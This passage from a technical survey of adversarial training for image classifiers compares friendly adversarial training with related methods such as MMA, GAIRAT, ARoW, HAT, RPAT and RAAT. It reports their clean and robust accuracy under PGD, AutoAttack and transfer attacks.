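| ViT-B-32 | 0 | 87.6% | 6.9% | 1.2% |
| ViT-B-32 | 1 | 81.3% | 16.5% | 2.9% |
| ViT-B-32 | 2 | 76.1% | 23.0% | 5.4% |
| ViT-B-32 | 10 | 58.6% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0 | 87.5% | 8.0% | 0.3% |
| ViT-B-16 | 1 | 82.0% | 20.0% | 4.8% |
| ViT-B-16 | 2 | 77.0% | 25.0% | 8.4% |
| ViT-B-16 | 10 | 54.2% | 29.0% | 16.1% |

Early stopping preserves far more clean accuracy here than it does on CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks. Clean accuracy is 17.5 points higher with τ = 2 than with τ = 10 on ViT-B-32, and 22.8 points higher on ViT-B-16. But neither network is robust at any τ, and with τ = 0 nearly every APGD attack succeeds.

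Multiplying robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images classified correctly under attack, which is the usual measure. For ViT-B-32 under PGD, this share is 17.5% at τ = 2 and 18.7% at τ = 10, so it nearly levels off by τ = 2, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues found for their own networks. Under APGD, it more than doubles over the same range, from 4.1% to 10.7%. For ViT-B-16, it falls from 19.3% to 15.7% under PGD but rises from 6.5% to 8.7% under APGD. The advice to choose τ between 0 and 3 therefore rests partly on tests with PGD. Larger values have some benefit under APGD, which is a stronger attack, but on ViT-B-16 robust accuracy rises by only about two points while clean accuracy drops by almost 23.

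Some of the figures are also erratic. On CIFAR-10, the APGD accuracy of ViT-B-16 was 13.7% at τ = 1, 5.4% at τ = 2 and 33.7% at τ = 10. Mahmood and colleagues report no repeated runs for these networks, so the drop at τ = 2 may reflect one bad training run. The overall rise from τ = 0 to τ = 10 is much larger and appears in every network.

### Attacks transferred from other models

An attacker without access to a network's weights can compute adversarial examples on a different model and hope that they also fool the target. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) tested this on two CIFAR-10 networks trained with FAT in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*. The ResNet-164 had 81.89% clean accuracy and 52.00% accuracy under a direct APGD attack, while the ViT-L-16 had 92.36% and 25.00%. In a second test, on only 200 images, accuracy under the same attack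 was 45.0% and 28.5%, so these figures are uncertain by several points.

The transfer tests used 1,000 images that all nine models in the study classified correctly. Besides the FAT ResNet and transformer, the seven other models included networks that randomly transform each image before classifying it and spiking networks, which pass signals as discrete pulses. Adversarial examples made for these seven models usually failed to fool the FAT networks. The ResNet classified 82.3% to 99.6% of them correctly, depending on which model they were made for, and the transformer 87.2% to 98.9% or slightly more.

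Most of this resistance is probably not specific to FAT. Attacks rarely transferred well between models with different architectures, and Rathbun and colleagues did not include a network trained with standard adversarial training. Examples made for the FAT transformer fooled one of the other defences, which also contains a vision transformer, 78.3% of the time, but examples made for that defence fooled the FAT transformer only 4.4% of the time. A FAT network can therefore be useful for making attacks on other models even when it resists attacks made for them.

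On Tiny ImageNet, the FAT transformer had almost no robustness, with 4.5% accuracy under direct APGD. Attacks made only for other models left it with between 28% and 34.5% accuracy, whichever models they targeted. These similar results suggest that the network already misclassified most of the clean images and that these attacks did little further damage.

### Attacks on several models at once

When attacks transfer poorly between networks, one possible defence is to choose among several networks, so that an attacker does not know which one will classify the image. Rathbun and colleagues also built an attack on such defences, called MAGE, which combines the gradients of several models and adjusts the weight given to each as it runs. They applied it to the two FAT networks together on CIFAR-10.

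| Attack | Accuracy of FAT ResNet-164 | Accuracy of FAT ViT-L-16 |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on the ResNet | 45.0% | 84.0% |
| APGD on the transformer | 76.0% | 28.5% |
| MAGE on both | 52.0% | 40.5% |

MAGE lowers each network's accuracy less than a direct attack on that network does, but it lowers both. If a defender picked one of the two networks at random for each image, average accuracy would be 64.5% under the first attack, 52.3% under the second and 46.3% under MAGE. Using two FAT networks with different architectures therefore helps much less when the attacker targets both.

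Rathbun and colleagues then calculated how often a defender should use each of seven models if the attacker responds as well as possible. The FAT ResNet received the largest share, 36.5%, and the FAT transformer only 3.5%. This mixture had 56.37% robust accuracy, compared with 45% for the most robust single model, the FAT ResNet. When up to four models could vote on an image, robust accuracy rose to 62.94% and clean accuracy to 93.7%.

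These figures cover only the attacks in the study, which may be too weak against large groups of models. In a separate test, MAGE attacked three networks that had no adversarial training, and their combined vote still classified 54.6% of the images correctly. Such networks usually have almost no accuracy under a direct attack. Rathbun and colleagues say that MAGE does not work well against more than two models, so the high robust accuracy of larger groups may be due as much to the weakness of the attack as to the defence.

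### Text

The friendly objective needs only a loss, a set of permitted changes and a way to search that set, so it could in principle apply to text. Hou and Liu provide some evidence about adversarial training on text, although they tested their own method, not FAT. They trained a BERT-based classifier to sort news articles by topic, then attacked it with TextFooler, which substitutes similar words to change the classifier's answers. A threshold between 0 and 0.9 limited how far a substitute's meaning could depart from that of the original word.

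Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy only slightly here, from 94.2% when training permitted no changes to 93.1% at the largest training threshold, while accuracy under the strongest attack rose from 7.9% to 23.3%. A milder attack could therefore recover at most about one point of clean accuracy, far less than on CIFAR-10. The main problem was poor robustness, which early stopping does not address. Hou and Liu's adaptive network reached 94.1% clean accuracy but only 19.8% under the strongest attack, less than the classifier trained for that attack.

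### Changes outside the ℓ∞ ball

FAT changes which point in the ball the network trains on but adds no new kind of perturbation, so there is no direct reason to expect it to protect better outside the ball than standard adversarial training does. How much protection carries over depends on the perturbation.

RobustBench has a separate ranking for ℓ2 attacks, which limit the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. A perturbation of this size changes each of the 3,072 pixel values by about 2.3/255 if it is spread evenly, which is well inside the usual ℓ∞ ball, but it can change a single value by 127/255, which is far outside. ℓ∞ training therefore covers some ℓ2 attacks and misses others. An adversarial patch, which may change a small area of the image by any amount, falls outside the ball almost by definition. RobustBench measured the robust accuracy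 of its FAT model only against ℓ∞ attacks.

Fog, noise and blur can change every pixel by more than 8/255, but they are not attacks, because nobody chooses them to fool the network. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under the heaviest artificial fog. They did not include FAT in their comparison. The clean and AutoAttack accuracies below come from their main ℓ∞ table.

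| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Accuracy in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% | 74.4% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, 2019 | 87.03% | 49.25% | 38.8% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 31.1% |
| Rice and colleagues, 2020 | 85.34% | 53.42% | 22.0% |

The three robust models scored between 36 and 52 points lower than the ordinary one. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that spatial frequency, the scale on which an image varies, may explain the gap, because fog changes brightness and contrast gradually over large areas, unlike fine pixel noise. They add that adversarial training helps on average across the full set of common corruptions, so fog is an unfavourable case.

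Neither clean accuracy nor AutoAttack accuracy predicts how the robust models rank in fog. Carmon and colleagues' model is the best of the three on both measures, but it scores 7.7 points lower than Engstrom and colleagues' model in fog. FAT's RobustBench figures are close to those of Rice and colleagues, but they are weak evidence of how FAT would do in bad weather. A developer who cares about bad weather would have to test for it directly.

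## Other methods that fit the attack to the example

FAT weakens the attack on images that PGD can push into the wrong class. Other researchers have adapted adversarial training to individual images by changing how far the attack converges, the attack radius, the image's weight in the loss, or its label. Some think images near the decision boundary need more emphasis, while others, like Zhang, Xu and colleagues, treat them more gently.

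### Attack strength

Curriculum adversarial training (Cai, Liu and Song, 2018) strengthens the attack during training by increasing the number of PGD steps. The network trains against a weak attack until its accuracy under that attack stops improving, and a step is then added. Batches also include examples from the weaker attacks to keep the network robust to them. The schedule is the same for all images, so the attack's strength depends on the network's progress and not on the difficulty of each image.

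Dynamic adversarial training, which Wang, Ma and colleagues proposed in 2019, makes this decision image by image. It measures how far the attack is from converging:

$$c(\tilde{x}) = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle \tilde{x} - x,\, g \rangle$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image $\tilde{x}$. The value $c$ is the largest further increase in loss possible inside the ball under a linear approximation. It reaches zero when every pixel with a non-zero gradient has moved as far as it can in the direction that raises the loss. PGD stops on an image once $c$ falls below a threshold, which declines to zero during training.

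This rule and early-stopped PGD both make attacks milder early in training, but they can do so for different images. In the earlier linear example, the clean image with a score of 1.0 has $c = 0.48$ and the one with a score of 3.0 has $c = 0.09$. With a threshold of 0.1, dynamic training pushes the first image to the edge of the ball and leaves the second unperturbed. FAT with τ = 0 stops the attack on the first image just past the decision boundary and runs the full attack on the second.

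In the results that Zhang, Xu and colleagues quoted, dynamic training was more accurate than curriculum training on clean images and under PGD-20, but those tests did not include AutoAttack.

Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner's adversarial training with early stopping (ATES) is closer to FAT. It cuts the attack short and lets the examples become harder as training proceeds. It is also meant to prevent the collapse that large radii cause, in which a network predicts the same class for every input. Its RobustBench model has 50.72% accuracy under AutoAttack and trades robustness for clean accuracy, much as early-stopped PGD did in Pang and colleagues' tests.

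### A separate radius for each image

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) blamed the loss of clean accuracy on using one attack radius for every image. An image near the boundary may change class under a small perturbation, and forcing a wide margin around it distorts the boundary. Their instance-adaptive training therefore stores a separate radius for each training image. The radius grows if the network still classifies the image correctly under an attack at a slightly larger radius, shrinks if an attack at the current radius already causes an error, and otherwise stays the same. They reported better clean accuracy with a small drop in robustness.

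Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which Ding and colleagues proposed in 2020, sets the radius for each image by searching for the decision boundary. If the network classifies an image correctly, the attack searches for the shortest perturbation that causes an error, and the network trains on the image with that perturbation. Lowering the loss on the perturbed image pushes the boundary away, so the next attack needs a larger perturbation. Once an image's margin (its distance to the boundary) exceeds a chosen limit, training no longer aims to increase it. If the network already misclassifies an image, it trains on the unperturbed image.

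MMA's training examples closely resemble friendly ones, since both lie just past the decision boundary. MMA minimises the size of the perturbation, whereas FAT minimises the loss. Like MMA, early-stopped PGD with τ = 0 leaves misclassified images unperturbed.

MMA performs poorly under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists an MMA model with 84.36% clean accuracy and 41.44% robust accuracy. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) collects published figures for CIFAR-10 on a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18. MMA had 85.50% clean accuracy and 37.20% under AutoAttack, while standard adversarial training with averaged weights had 83.50% and 49.89%. MMA gained 2 points on clean images and lost almost 13 under attack. On CIFAR-100, it gained 3.3 points and lost 7.4.

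The results being compared come from different training programs, but the loss is too large to ignore. Training at the boundary only teaches the network a slightly larger margin than it already has. If an image's margin grows slowly or stops growing, training never uses a perturbation near the test radius on that image. FAT limits this problem by raising τ, which eventually pushes most images well past the boundary.

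### GAIRAT and the attacks that exposed it

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) came in 2021 from a group that included several of FAT's authors. It counts the same thing as early-stopped PGD, the number of steps until the network errs, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion from it. The attack runs at full strength on every image, and images that fall quickly receive more weight in the loss:

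$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\left(5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\right)}{2}$$

Here κ is the number of attack steps needed to fool the network, and K is the maximum number of steps. When K is 10, an image has a weight of 0.98 if the attack succeeds after three steps, 0.50 after five, and 0.02 after seven. If the attack still fails after ten steps, the weight is about 0.00005, so the network learns almost nothing from images it already classifies robustly.

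GAIRAT appeared much more robust than standard adversarial training under ordinary PGD, but it was less robust under AutoAttack. Yang and colleagues retrained it on a WRN-34-10 and measured 67.27% robust accuracy under PGD-20, almost 10 points above standard adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 46.41%, 7.6 points below the 53.98% for standard adversarial training. On SVHN, GAIRAT fell from 70.29% under PGD-20 to 38.26% under AutoAttack, while standard adversarial training fell from 59.05% to 47.66%.

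They also ran AutoAttack's components separately on CIFAR-10, for GAIRAT and for their own method, ARoW.

| Attack | GAIRAT | ARoW |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 85.44% | 87.65% |
| PGD-20 | 67.27% | 58.38% |
| Self-adjusting PGD, cross-entropy | 63.14% | 56.07% |
| Self-adjusting PGD, logit-ratio loss | 46.48% | 55.17% |
| FAB | 49.35% | 56.69% |
| Square Attack | 55.19% | 63.50% |

GAIRAT is robust only to attacks that use cross-entropy. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, finds more errors on GAIRAT than either cross-entropy attack does, which is a standard sign of gradient masking. On ARoW, Square Attack is the weakest of the five attacks, as expected for a network with usable gradients.

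Hitaj and colleagues had found the weakness in 2021 with a small change to PGD. They multiplied the network's logits by a positive constant before computing the loss, which doesn't change the network's predictions. Against a GAIRAT network trained only on CIFAR-10, this lowered robust accuracy from about 55% to about 44%.

Such a change can matter because the gradient of the cross-entropy averages the directions towards all the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities. In the earlier example, a network gave a photograph probabilities of 0.40 for "bird", 0.35 for "deer" and 0.25 for "frog", and PGD darkened a pixel that it should have brightened to reach "deer". Multiplying the logits by 10 makes "deer" 29 times as probable as "frog" instead of 1.4 times. The direction towards "deer" then dominates, and PGD brightens the pixel.

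Yang and colleagues instead attribute the gap to gradients that are almost zero. But PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, so a small gradient does not stop it unless rounding turns it into exactly zero. Gradients that point in a misleading direction seem a more likely cause. This would also fit GAIRAT's weighting, since training that gives secure images little weight does little to widen the differences between their class logits.

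Later attempts to fix the weighting have not done much better. MAIL (2021) replaces the step count with margins between class probabilities, because steps are a coarse measure of distance. In Wang and Liu's collection, MAIL has 79.50% clean accuracy and 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack on the PreActResNet-18, compared with 78.70% and 37.70% for GAIRAT. Both MAIL figures are below those for standard training with averaged weights.

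### ARoW

ARoW also puts more emphasis on vulnerable images, but it survives AutoAttack. It minimises

$$\ell_{\text{LS}}(f(x), y) + 2\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde{x})\right)\left(1 - p_y(\tilde{x})\right)$$

The weight λ has the same role as β in TRADES. The loss $\ell_{\text{LS}}$ is cross-entropy with label smoothing, which takes part of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it equally over all classes. With ten classes and a smoothing factor of 0.2, the target is 0.82 for the correct class and 0.02 for each of the others.

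The last factor distinguishes ARoW from TRADES. It is 0.1 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the perturbed image, and rises to 0.8 if that probability drops to 0.2. MART has a similar factor but computes it on the clean image, so it gives more weight to images that are hard to classify even without an attack.

Yang and colleagues derive the factor from an upper bound on adversarial risk. A perturbation can cause an error only if the model then gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so their bound ignores perturbed images for which that probability is higher. They then replace the strict cutoff with the smooth factor. The KL divergence is not an upper bound on the number of errors, as they acknowledge, so the final loss is no longer guaranteed to bound the adversarial risk.

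ARoW's gains over TRADES were mostly on the less robust images, which its loss emphasizes. Yang and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 test images by the probability that a standard adversarially trained network gave the correct class under attack. Among images below 0.3, TRADES withstood PGD-10 on 317 and ARoW on 357. Among those above 0.7, the counts were 3,524 and 3,529. Results also improved for cats, the hardest class, with robust accuracy rising from 26.1% to 30.2% and clean accuracy from 65.9% to 75.1%.

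These results count against the simple view that hard images always need less pressure. But ARoW puts more weight on the KL term, which compares two of the network's own predictions, while GAIRAT puts more weight on the loss for the correct label, even on images that the network cannot yet classify.

Another experiment by Yang and colleagues does support treating misclassified images more gently. Their variant weights the KL term by $p_y(x)$, the probability of the correct class on the clean image, so the term counts less for images the model gets wrong, the opposite of MART. Clean accuracy was 88.53%, compared with 83.17% for MART, and accuracy under the logit-ratio attack was 54.79%, compared with 51.87%. The variant also applies its main loss to clean images, whereas MART uses perturbed ones, so the weighting may not explain the whole difference.

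Early-stopped PGD changed clean and robust accuracy more for ARoW than for TRADES. This may be because early stopping weakens ARoW's penalty twice, since a milder example has both a smaller KL divergence and a smaller weighting factor. In the linear example, the product of the two for the image that starts with a score of −0.5 is 0.05 after the two steps that τ = 2 allows, compared with 0.27 after full PGD. The images that ARoW normally emphasizes therefore lose most of their influence.

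### Helper examples and excessive margins

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) explain the lost clean accuracy differently. They argue that adversarial training moves the decision boundary further than robustness requires. The network learns to keep its prediction unchanged along the direction of the attack, even well beyond the attack radius, and can then misclassify clean images of other classes.

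Their helper-based adversarial training (HAT) keeps the TRADES loss and adds one more term:

$$\gamma\,\ell\left(f(x + 2(\tilde{x} - x)),\; f_{\text{pre}}(\tilde{x})\right)$$

The helper example lies in the same direction from the clean image as the adversarial example but twice as far away, so up to 16/255 when the radius is 8/255. Its label is the class that $f_{\text{pre}}$, a network trained only on clean images, assigns to the adversarial example.

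Suppose the attack perturbs a bird towards "deer". TRADES trains the network to keep predicting "bird" at the edge of the ball. If the ordinary network classifies that point as a deer, HAT also trains the network to predict "deer" for a helper example at twice that distance, so the boundary must lie between the two points. If the ordinary network still classifies the point at the edge as a bird, HAT labels the helper example "bird", which widens the margin instead.

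HAT and FAT are both based on the idea that adversarial training demands too much near the decision boundary. FAT's cross-over explanation is that perturbed images land among another class, so the network has to learn a contorted boundary, whereas in HAT's explanation the boundary may be smooth but sits too far out. FAT weakens the attack inside the ball, which can leave errors there uncorrected. HAT keeps the full attack and adds a limit outside the ball, so it should put less robustness at risk.

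The results match this expectation, though the gains are small. Yang and colleagues ran each method below three times, training a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with averaged weights.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.02% | 57.50% | 53.98% |
| TRADES | 85.86% | 56.79% | 54.31% |
| HAT | 86.98% | 56.81% | 54.63% |
| ARoW | 87.65% | 58.38% | 55.15% |

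With weight averaging, HAT added 1.1 points of clean accuracy and 0.3 points of AutoAttack accuracy to TRADES. Without it, the gains were 2.1 and 0.2 points. Part of the gain in clean accuracy may come from a lower robustness weight, which usually raises clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues set this weight to 4 for HAT and 6 for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, HAT lowered clean accuracy from 62.23% to 60.42% and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 29.07% to 29.42%. If excess margin were the main cause of lost clean accuracy, HAT should have raised it on CIFAR-100 too.

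HAT also had lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each method was measured on its weakest class, at 65.40% compared with 67.10% for TRADES and 74.51% for ARoW. Moving the boundary back therefore does not necessarily help with the images most often misclassified because of its position.

### Are hard examples already over-learned?

Wang and Liu dispute the assumption behind most of these methods, that a network fails on some images because it has not learned them well enough under attack. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training and compared the logits for each clean image with those for its PGD-20 version. On images where the attack succeeded, the logits had changed less, on average, than on images where it failed. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with other networks.

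They conclude that adversarial training over-learns the images it fails on. It makes the network insensitive to perturbations of those images, so the perturbations no longer help move the decision boundary to a suitable place.

A simpler explanation fits the measurement equally well. Images close to the boundary need only a small change in logits to switch class, while an image with a large lead for the correct class can undergo a large change and still be classified correctly. Images on which the attack succeeded will therefore tend to show smaller changes than those on which it failed, whatever the network has learned.

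Wang and Liu found the opposite pattern in an ordinarily trained network, where failures changed more. But they tested that network with random noise and the adversarially trained one with PGD. Because both the training and the test perturbation differed, the comparison doesn't show that adversarial training alone caused the reversal.

Their method, robust perception adversarial training (RPAT), keeps the full attack and adds a penalty on how the logits change between the clean and the adversarial image. At its default setting, the penalty uses the midpoint $x_m$ between the two. If $z(x)$ denotes the logits, it is proportional to

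$$\left\| 2z(x_m) - z(x) - z(\tilde{x}) \right\|^2$$

The penalty is zero when the logits at the midpoint are the average of those at the ends, so it encourages the logits to move in a straight line. Wang and Liu describe the aim as a smooth change in the network's perception as the perturbation grows. However, the formula does not require any change, because logits that stay constant along the path also have a penalty of zero.

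RPAT produced modest gains on the ResNet-18. All figures below are for CIFAR-10. Consistency training, one of the baselines, trains the model to make similar predictions on attacked versions of two altered copies of the same image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| Standard with RPAT | 83.20% | 48.00% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% |
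| TRADES with RPAT | 80.02% | 47.47% |
| MART | 77.93% | 46.70% |
| MART with RPAT | 75.44% | 47.03% |
| Consistency training | 83.42% | 47.72% |
| Consistency training with RPAT | 84.12% | 48.98% |

Adding RPAT improved both robustness and clean accuracy for standard training and consistency training, while TRADES and MART each gained on one measure and lost on the other. For standard training, ordinary tuning matters as much as RPAT. Pang and colleagues' standard ResNet-18 with fixed batch-normalization averages did better on both measures than standard training with RPAT.

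Wang and Liu also added their penalty to ReBAT, a recent method that combines weight averaging with a slower reduction of the learning rate. On a WRN-34-10, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 85.25% to 86.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 54.78% to 54.97%. ARoW had already reached 87.65% and 55.15% on this architecture, although in another training program. With CutMix, an image-mixing augmentation, the combined method reached 87.57% and 55.79%.

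RPAT is not direct evidence for milder attacks, because it still applies the full attack to every image. A test of ReBAT in the same paper is more relevant. ReBAT has an option to enlarge the training radius, for example to 10/255, after the learning rate first drops. On a PreActResNet-18, this stronger late attack lowered ReBAT's clean accuracy by 4.5 points, from 82.09% to 77.57%, and raised its AutoAttack accuracy only from 50.72% to 50.91%.

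### Smaller perturbations near the boundary

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tested milder perturbations more directly. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255 and picked out the correctly classified images that an attack at one-tenth of that radius could make the network misclassify. They call these boundary samples. In separate runs, they reduced the perturbation of these images to 0.8/255 or removed it.

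Robust accuracy hardly changed in either case, and clean accuracy improved when the boundary samples kept a suitably small perturbation. But reducing the perturbation of the other images badly damaged robustness. All these runs used misclassified images in training without perturbing them, as in MMA.

This is good evidence that the full attack is unnecessary for images very close to the boundary, but it doesn't cover every image that PGD can fool. A perturbation of 0.8/255, less than half of one PGD step of 0.007, can move a boundary sample across. FAT also shortens the attack on images that need two or more steps, and this experiment places those images among the ones that need full perturbations. That may be why early-stopped PGD lost about two points under AutoAttack in Pang and colleagues' tests.

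Wang and colleagues built robust alignment adversarial training (RAAT) on this finding. RAAT reduces the radius to a fixed fraction for boundary samples and keeps it unchanged for the rest. It also makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping and flipping, attacks both and blends the two adversarial results. An added consistency term encourages the network's prediction for the blend to match the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies.

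On the ResNet-18, standard training had 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% under AutoAttack, while RAAT had 83.69% and 47.94%. Consistency training, which does not reduce any perturbation, had 83.42% and 47.72%. Most of the gain over standard training may therefore come from consistency rather than the smaller perturbations. On a WRN-28-10, RAAT had almost the same clean accuracy as standard training (87.54% against 87.49%), and its AutoAttack accuracy was 0.8 points higher.

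A version of RAAT built on ReBAT reached 82.76% accuracy on clean images and 51.65% under AutoAttack on a PreActResNet-18, compared with 82.09% and 50.72% for ReBAT alone. Wang and colleagues list RPAT in the same comparison at 82.27% and 50.75%, but Wang and Liu had reported 82.63% and 51.00% for it. RAAT's advantage over those higher figures is 0.1 points on clean images and 0.7 under AutoAttack.

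### Memorised labels

Training can be made less demanding on hard examples without reducing the perturbation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, attribute the problem to the label. They define difficulty by how often the network misclassifies an example during training, so their hard examples include atypical images and possibly mislabeled ones, as well as images near a decision boundary.

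Lee and colleagues' theory uses a linear classifier with two classes. Suppose a hard example lies at a distance of 1 on the correct side of the boundary and an easy one at a distance of 4. Ignoring a factor for the size of the input, the gradient of the loss is one minus the probability of the correct class, which is 0.27 for the hard example and 0.02 for the easy one. An attack that moves both by 1 towards the boundary raises these values to 0.50 and 0.05, so the gap between them grows from 0.25 to 0.45. They prove that the gap grows under certain conditions, including a limit on the size of the attack, and that larger perturbations widen it further.

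Lee and colleagues then followed the 10,000 hardest and the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images through adversarial training. After the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, the network began to classify more of the hard images correctly under attack, while its robust accuracy on test images started to fall. Accuracy on the easy images did not change. The effect was stronger at larger training radii. They take this as a sign that the network memorised the labels of the hard images without learning anything it could apply to new ones.

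This could explain the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues described. The timing alone cannot establish the cause, but when Lee and colleagues removed hard examples from training, accuracy on test images improved. Robust accuracy after adversarial training improved more than clean accuracy after ordinary training. Choosing which examples to remove is difficult in practice, because nobody knows in advance how hard an example must be before it does more harm than good.

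Their alternative, difficulty proportional label smoothing, keeps every example and the full-strength attack, but softens each label according to the example's difficulty. An easy image of a bird keeps a target close to 1 for "bird", while a hard one gets a lower target, with the remainder spread across the other classes, so the network is less likely to memorise it.

Their theory gives some support to milder perturbations, because a smaller attack adds less difficulty to an already hard example. But FAT still trains the model to fit the full label of each friendly example, even when that label is wrong. Stopping PGD early limits how far the image moves but doesn't make its label more plausible.

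Memorisation may also explain why ARoW can regularise vulnerable images more strongly and still gain robustness. Its KL term penalises differences between the clean and perturbed predictions, so the network can keep this term low on an image with a doubtful label without learning that label. Label smoothing softens the remaining loss on the clean image. In Yang and colleagues' tests on a WRN-34-10, smoothing raised ARoW's clean accuracy from 86.83% to 87.65% but its AutoAttack accuracy only from 55.01% to 55.15%, so most of its robustness advantage over TRADES came from the weighted KL term.

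## Training on perturbations that make examples easier

A friendly adversarial example is mild, but it still fools the network. Several other methods change training images in the opposite direction, so that the correct label becomes easier to predict. The two objectives differ only in the constraint:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{FAT:}\quad & \min_{\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon[x]} \ell(f(\tilde{x}), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell(f(\tilde{x}), y) - \min_{c} \ell(f(\tilde{x}), c) \ge \rho \\
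\text{Loss-lowering:}\quad & \min_{\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon[x]} \ell(f(\tilde{x}), y)
\end{aligned}$$

PGD can find a loss-lowering perturbation by subtracting the sign of the gradient at each step instead of adding it. In the earlier linear example, an image with a score of 1.0 has a loss of 0.31 before any change. FAT with τ = 0 raises the loss to 0.80. A full loss-lowering perturbation raises the score to 2.79 and cuts the loss to 0.06.

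Whether such images make a network more robust depends on how the training loss uses them. The strongest attack on a linear classifier lowers its score from $s$ to $s - \epsilon\|w\|_1$, and the strongest loss-lowering perturbation raises it to $s + \epsilon\|w\|_1$. Training the classifier to label the easier image correctly therefore encourages large weights, which also make attacks more effective. Penalizing the difference between its predictions on the easier and clean images encourages small weights instead.

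### Simplified images and clean accuracy

Marullo, Tiezzi and colleagues (2021) designed *Friendly Training* to improve accuracy on ordinary images rather than resistance to attacks. They argued that a network early in training cannot yet make good use of noisy or unusual examples, so their method simplifies these examples at first and gradually restores them.

For each batch, Friendly Training holds the network's weights fixed and adds a perturbation δ to every image. It starts δ at zero and adjusts it by gradient descent to lower the loss, then updates the weights on the altered images. The steps use the gradient itself, not only its sign, and the method doesn't restrict the altered image to a ball around the original, so the size of the change depends on the step size and the number of steps. The method stops altering an image once the network classifies it correctly with high confidence,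 for example 0.95. FAT, by contrast, stops its attack soon after the network misclassifies the image.

The number of steps $k_t$ at training iteration $t$ follows a quadratic schedule:

$$k_t = k_1 \max\left(1 - \frac{t-1}{t_{\text{end}}},\, 0\right)^2$$

If training starts with 120 simplification steps per image and simplification ends halfway through training, each image gets about 30 steps a quarter of the way through. After the halfway point, the network trains only on original images. Training has to end on original images because simplifying an image requires its correct label, which is unknown for a new image.

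FAT has an explicit plan over time when τ follows a schedule, although Marullo and colleagues say it has none. Both methods then make training gradually harder, as Friendly Training simplifies the examples less and FAT uses stronger attacks.

A successor replaces the separate search for each image with a second network. Marullo, Tiezzi and colleagues (2021), in *Being Friends Instead of Adversaries*, reasoned that similar images need similar simplifications, which one network could learn. This auxiliary network $s$, with weights θ, takes an image and returns an altered one of the same size. Training alternates between the two networks, and the auxiliary one minimizes

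$$\ell(f(s(x, \theta)), y) + \lambda\,\|s(x, \theta) - x\|_2^2$$

The second term penalizes large changes. Its weight λ rises from zero to three-quarters of its maximum by the middle of the schedule and keeps rising until the end. Marullo and colleagues then remove the auxiliary network and finish training on the original images.

They tested both methods on five sets of small greyscale images. Three contain handwritten digits that are rotated, placed on photographic backgrounds or both. The fourth contains rectangles to be classified as tall or wide, and the fifth contains shapes to be classified as convex or not. The table gives clean accuracy for a network with four convolutional layers, averaged over three runs.

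| Images | Ordinary training | Friendly Training | With auxiliary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits on photographs | 94.85% | 94.97% | 95.04% |
| Rotated digits on photographs | 76.95% | 77.19% | 77.78% |
| Rotated digits | 93.42% | 93.05% | 93.52% |
| Rectangles | 91.90% | 92.68% | 93.73% |
| Convex shapes | 96.99% | 97.13% | 97.22% |

Most gains are below one point. The largest, 1.8 points on the rectangles dataset, roughly equals the standard deviation of the ordinary runs. Friendly Training also improved a smaller convolutional network on four of the five datasets, but it helped fully connected networks in only two of ten comparisons. The perturbations may explain this difference. In convolutional networks they concentrated on the digits, whereas in fully connected networks they altered most of the image and made it look artificial.

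The auxiliary network was more useful on some other tasks. It raised accuracy in classifying film reviews as positive or negative from 86.73% to 88.07%, while the original method lowered it to 86.34%. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network improved from 70.25% to 71.00%. The benefit was clearest when Marullo and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels. With 10% of the labels shuffled, a ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 90.70% to 91.90%, compared with 91.08% for the original method, and the gain grew to about 8 points at high noise levels.

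One possible reason is that the auxiliary network sees the image but not its label. The original method computes each change from the label, so it makes a mislabelled deer look more like the class it is wrongly labelled as. The auxiliary network has to learn changes that suit most similar images, so individual wrong labels should affect it less. But in this experiment, the ResNet-18 first trained on unaltered images at a tenth of the usual starting learning rate, which may itself have limited how many wrong labels it memorized.

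Training with the auxiliary network took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training. Neither paper measured robust accuracy, and the second leaves robustness to adversarial examples for future work.

### Easy copies with separate normalization

Asadulaev, Panfilov and Filchenkov (2022), in *Easy Batch Normalization*, did test robustness. A targeted attack normally changes an image to lower the loss for a wrong class the attacker has chosen. They target the correct class instead, which produces an easy copy of the image. The network trains on these copies with separate batch-normalization layers, so that their statistics do not mix with those of ordinary images. AdvProp, an earlier method, does the same with adversarial examples.

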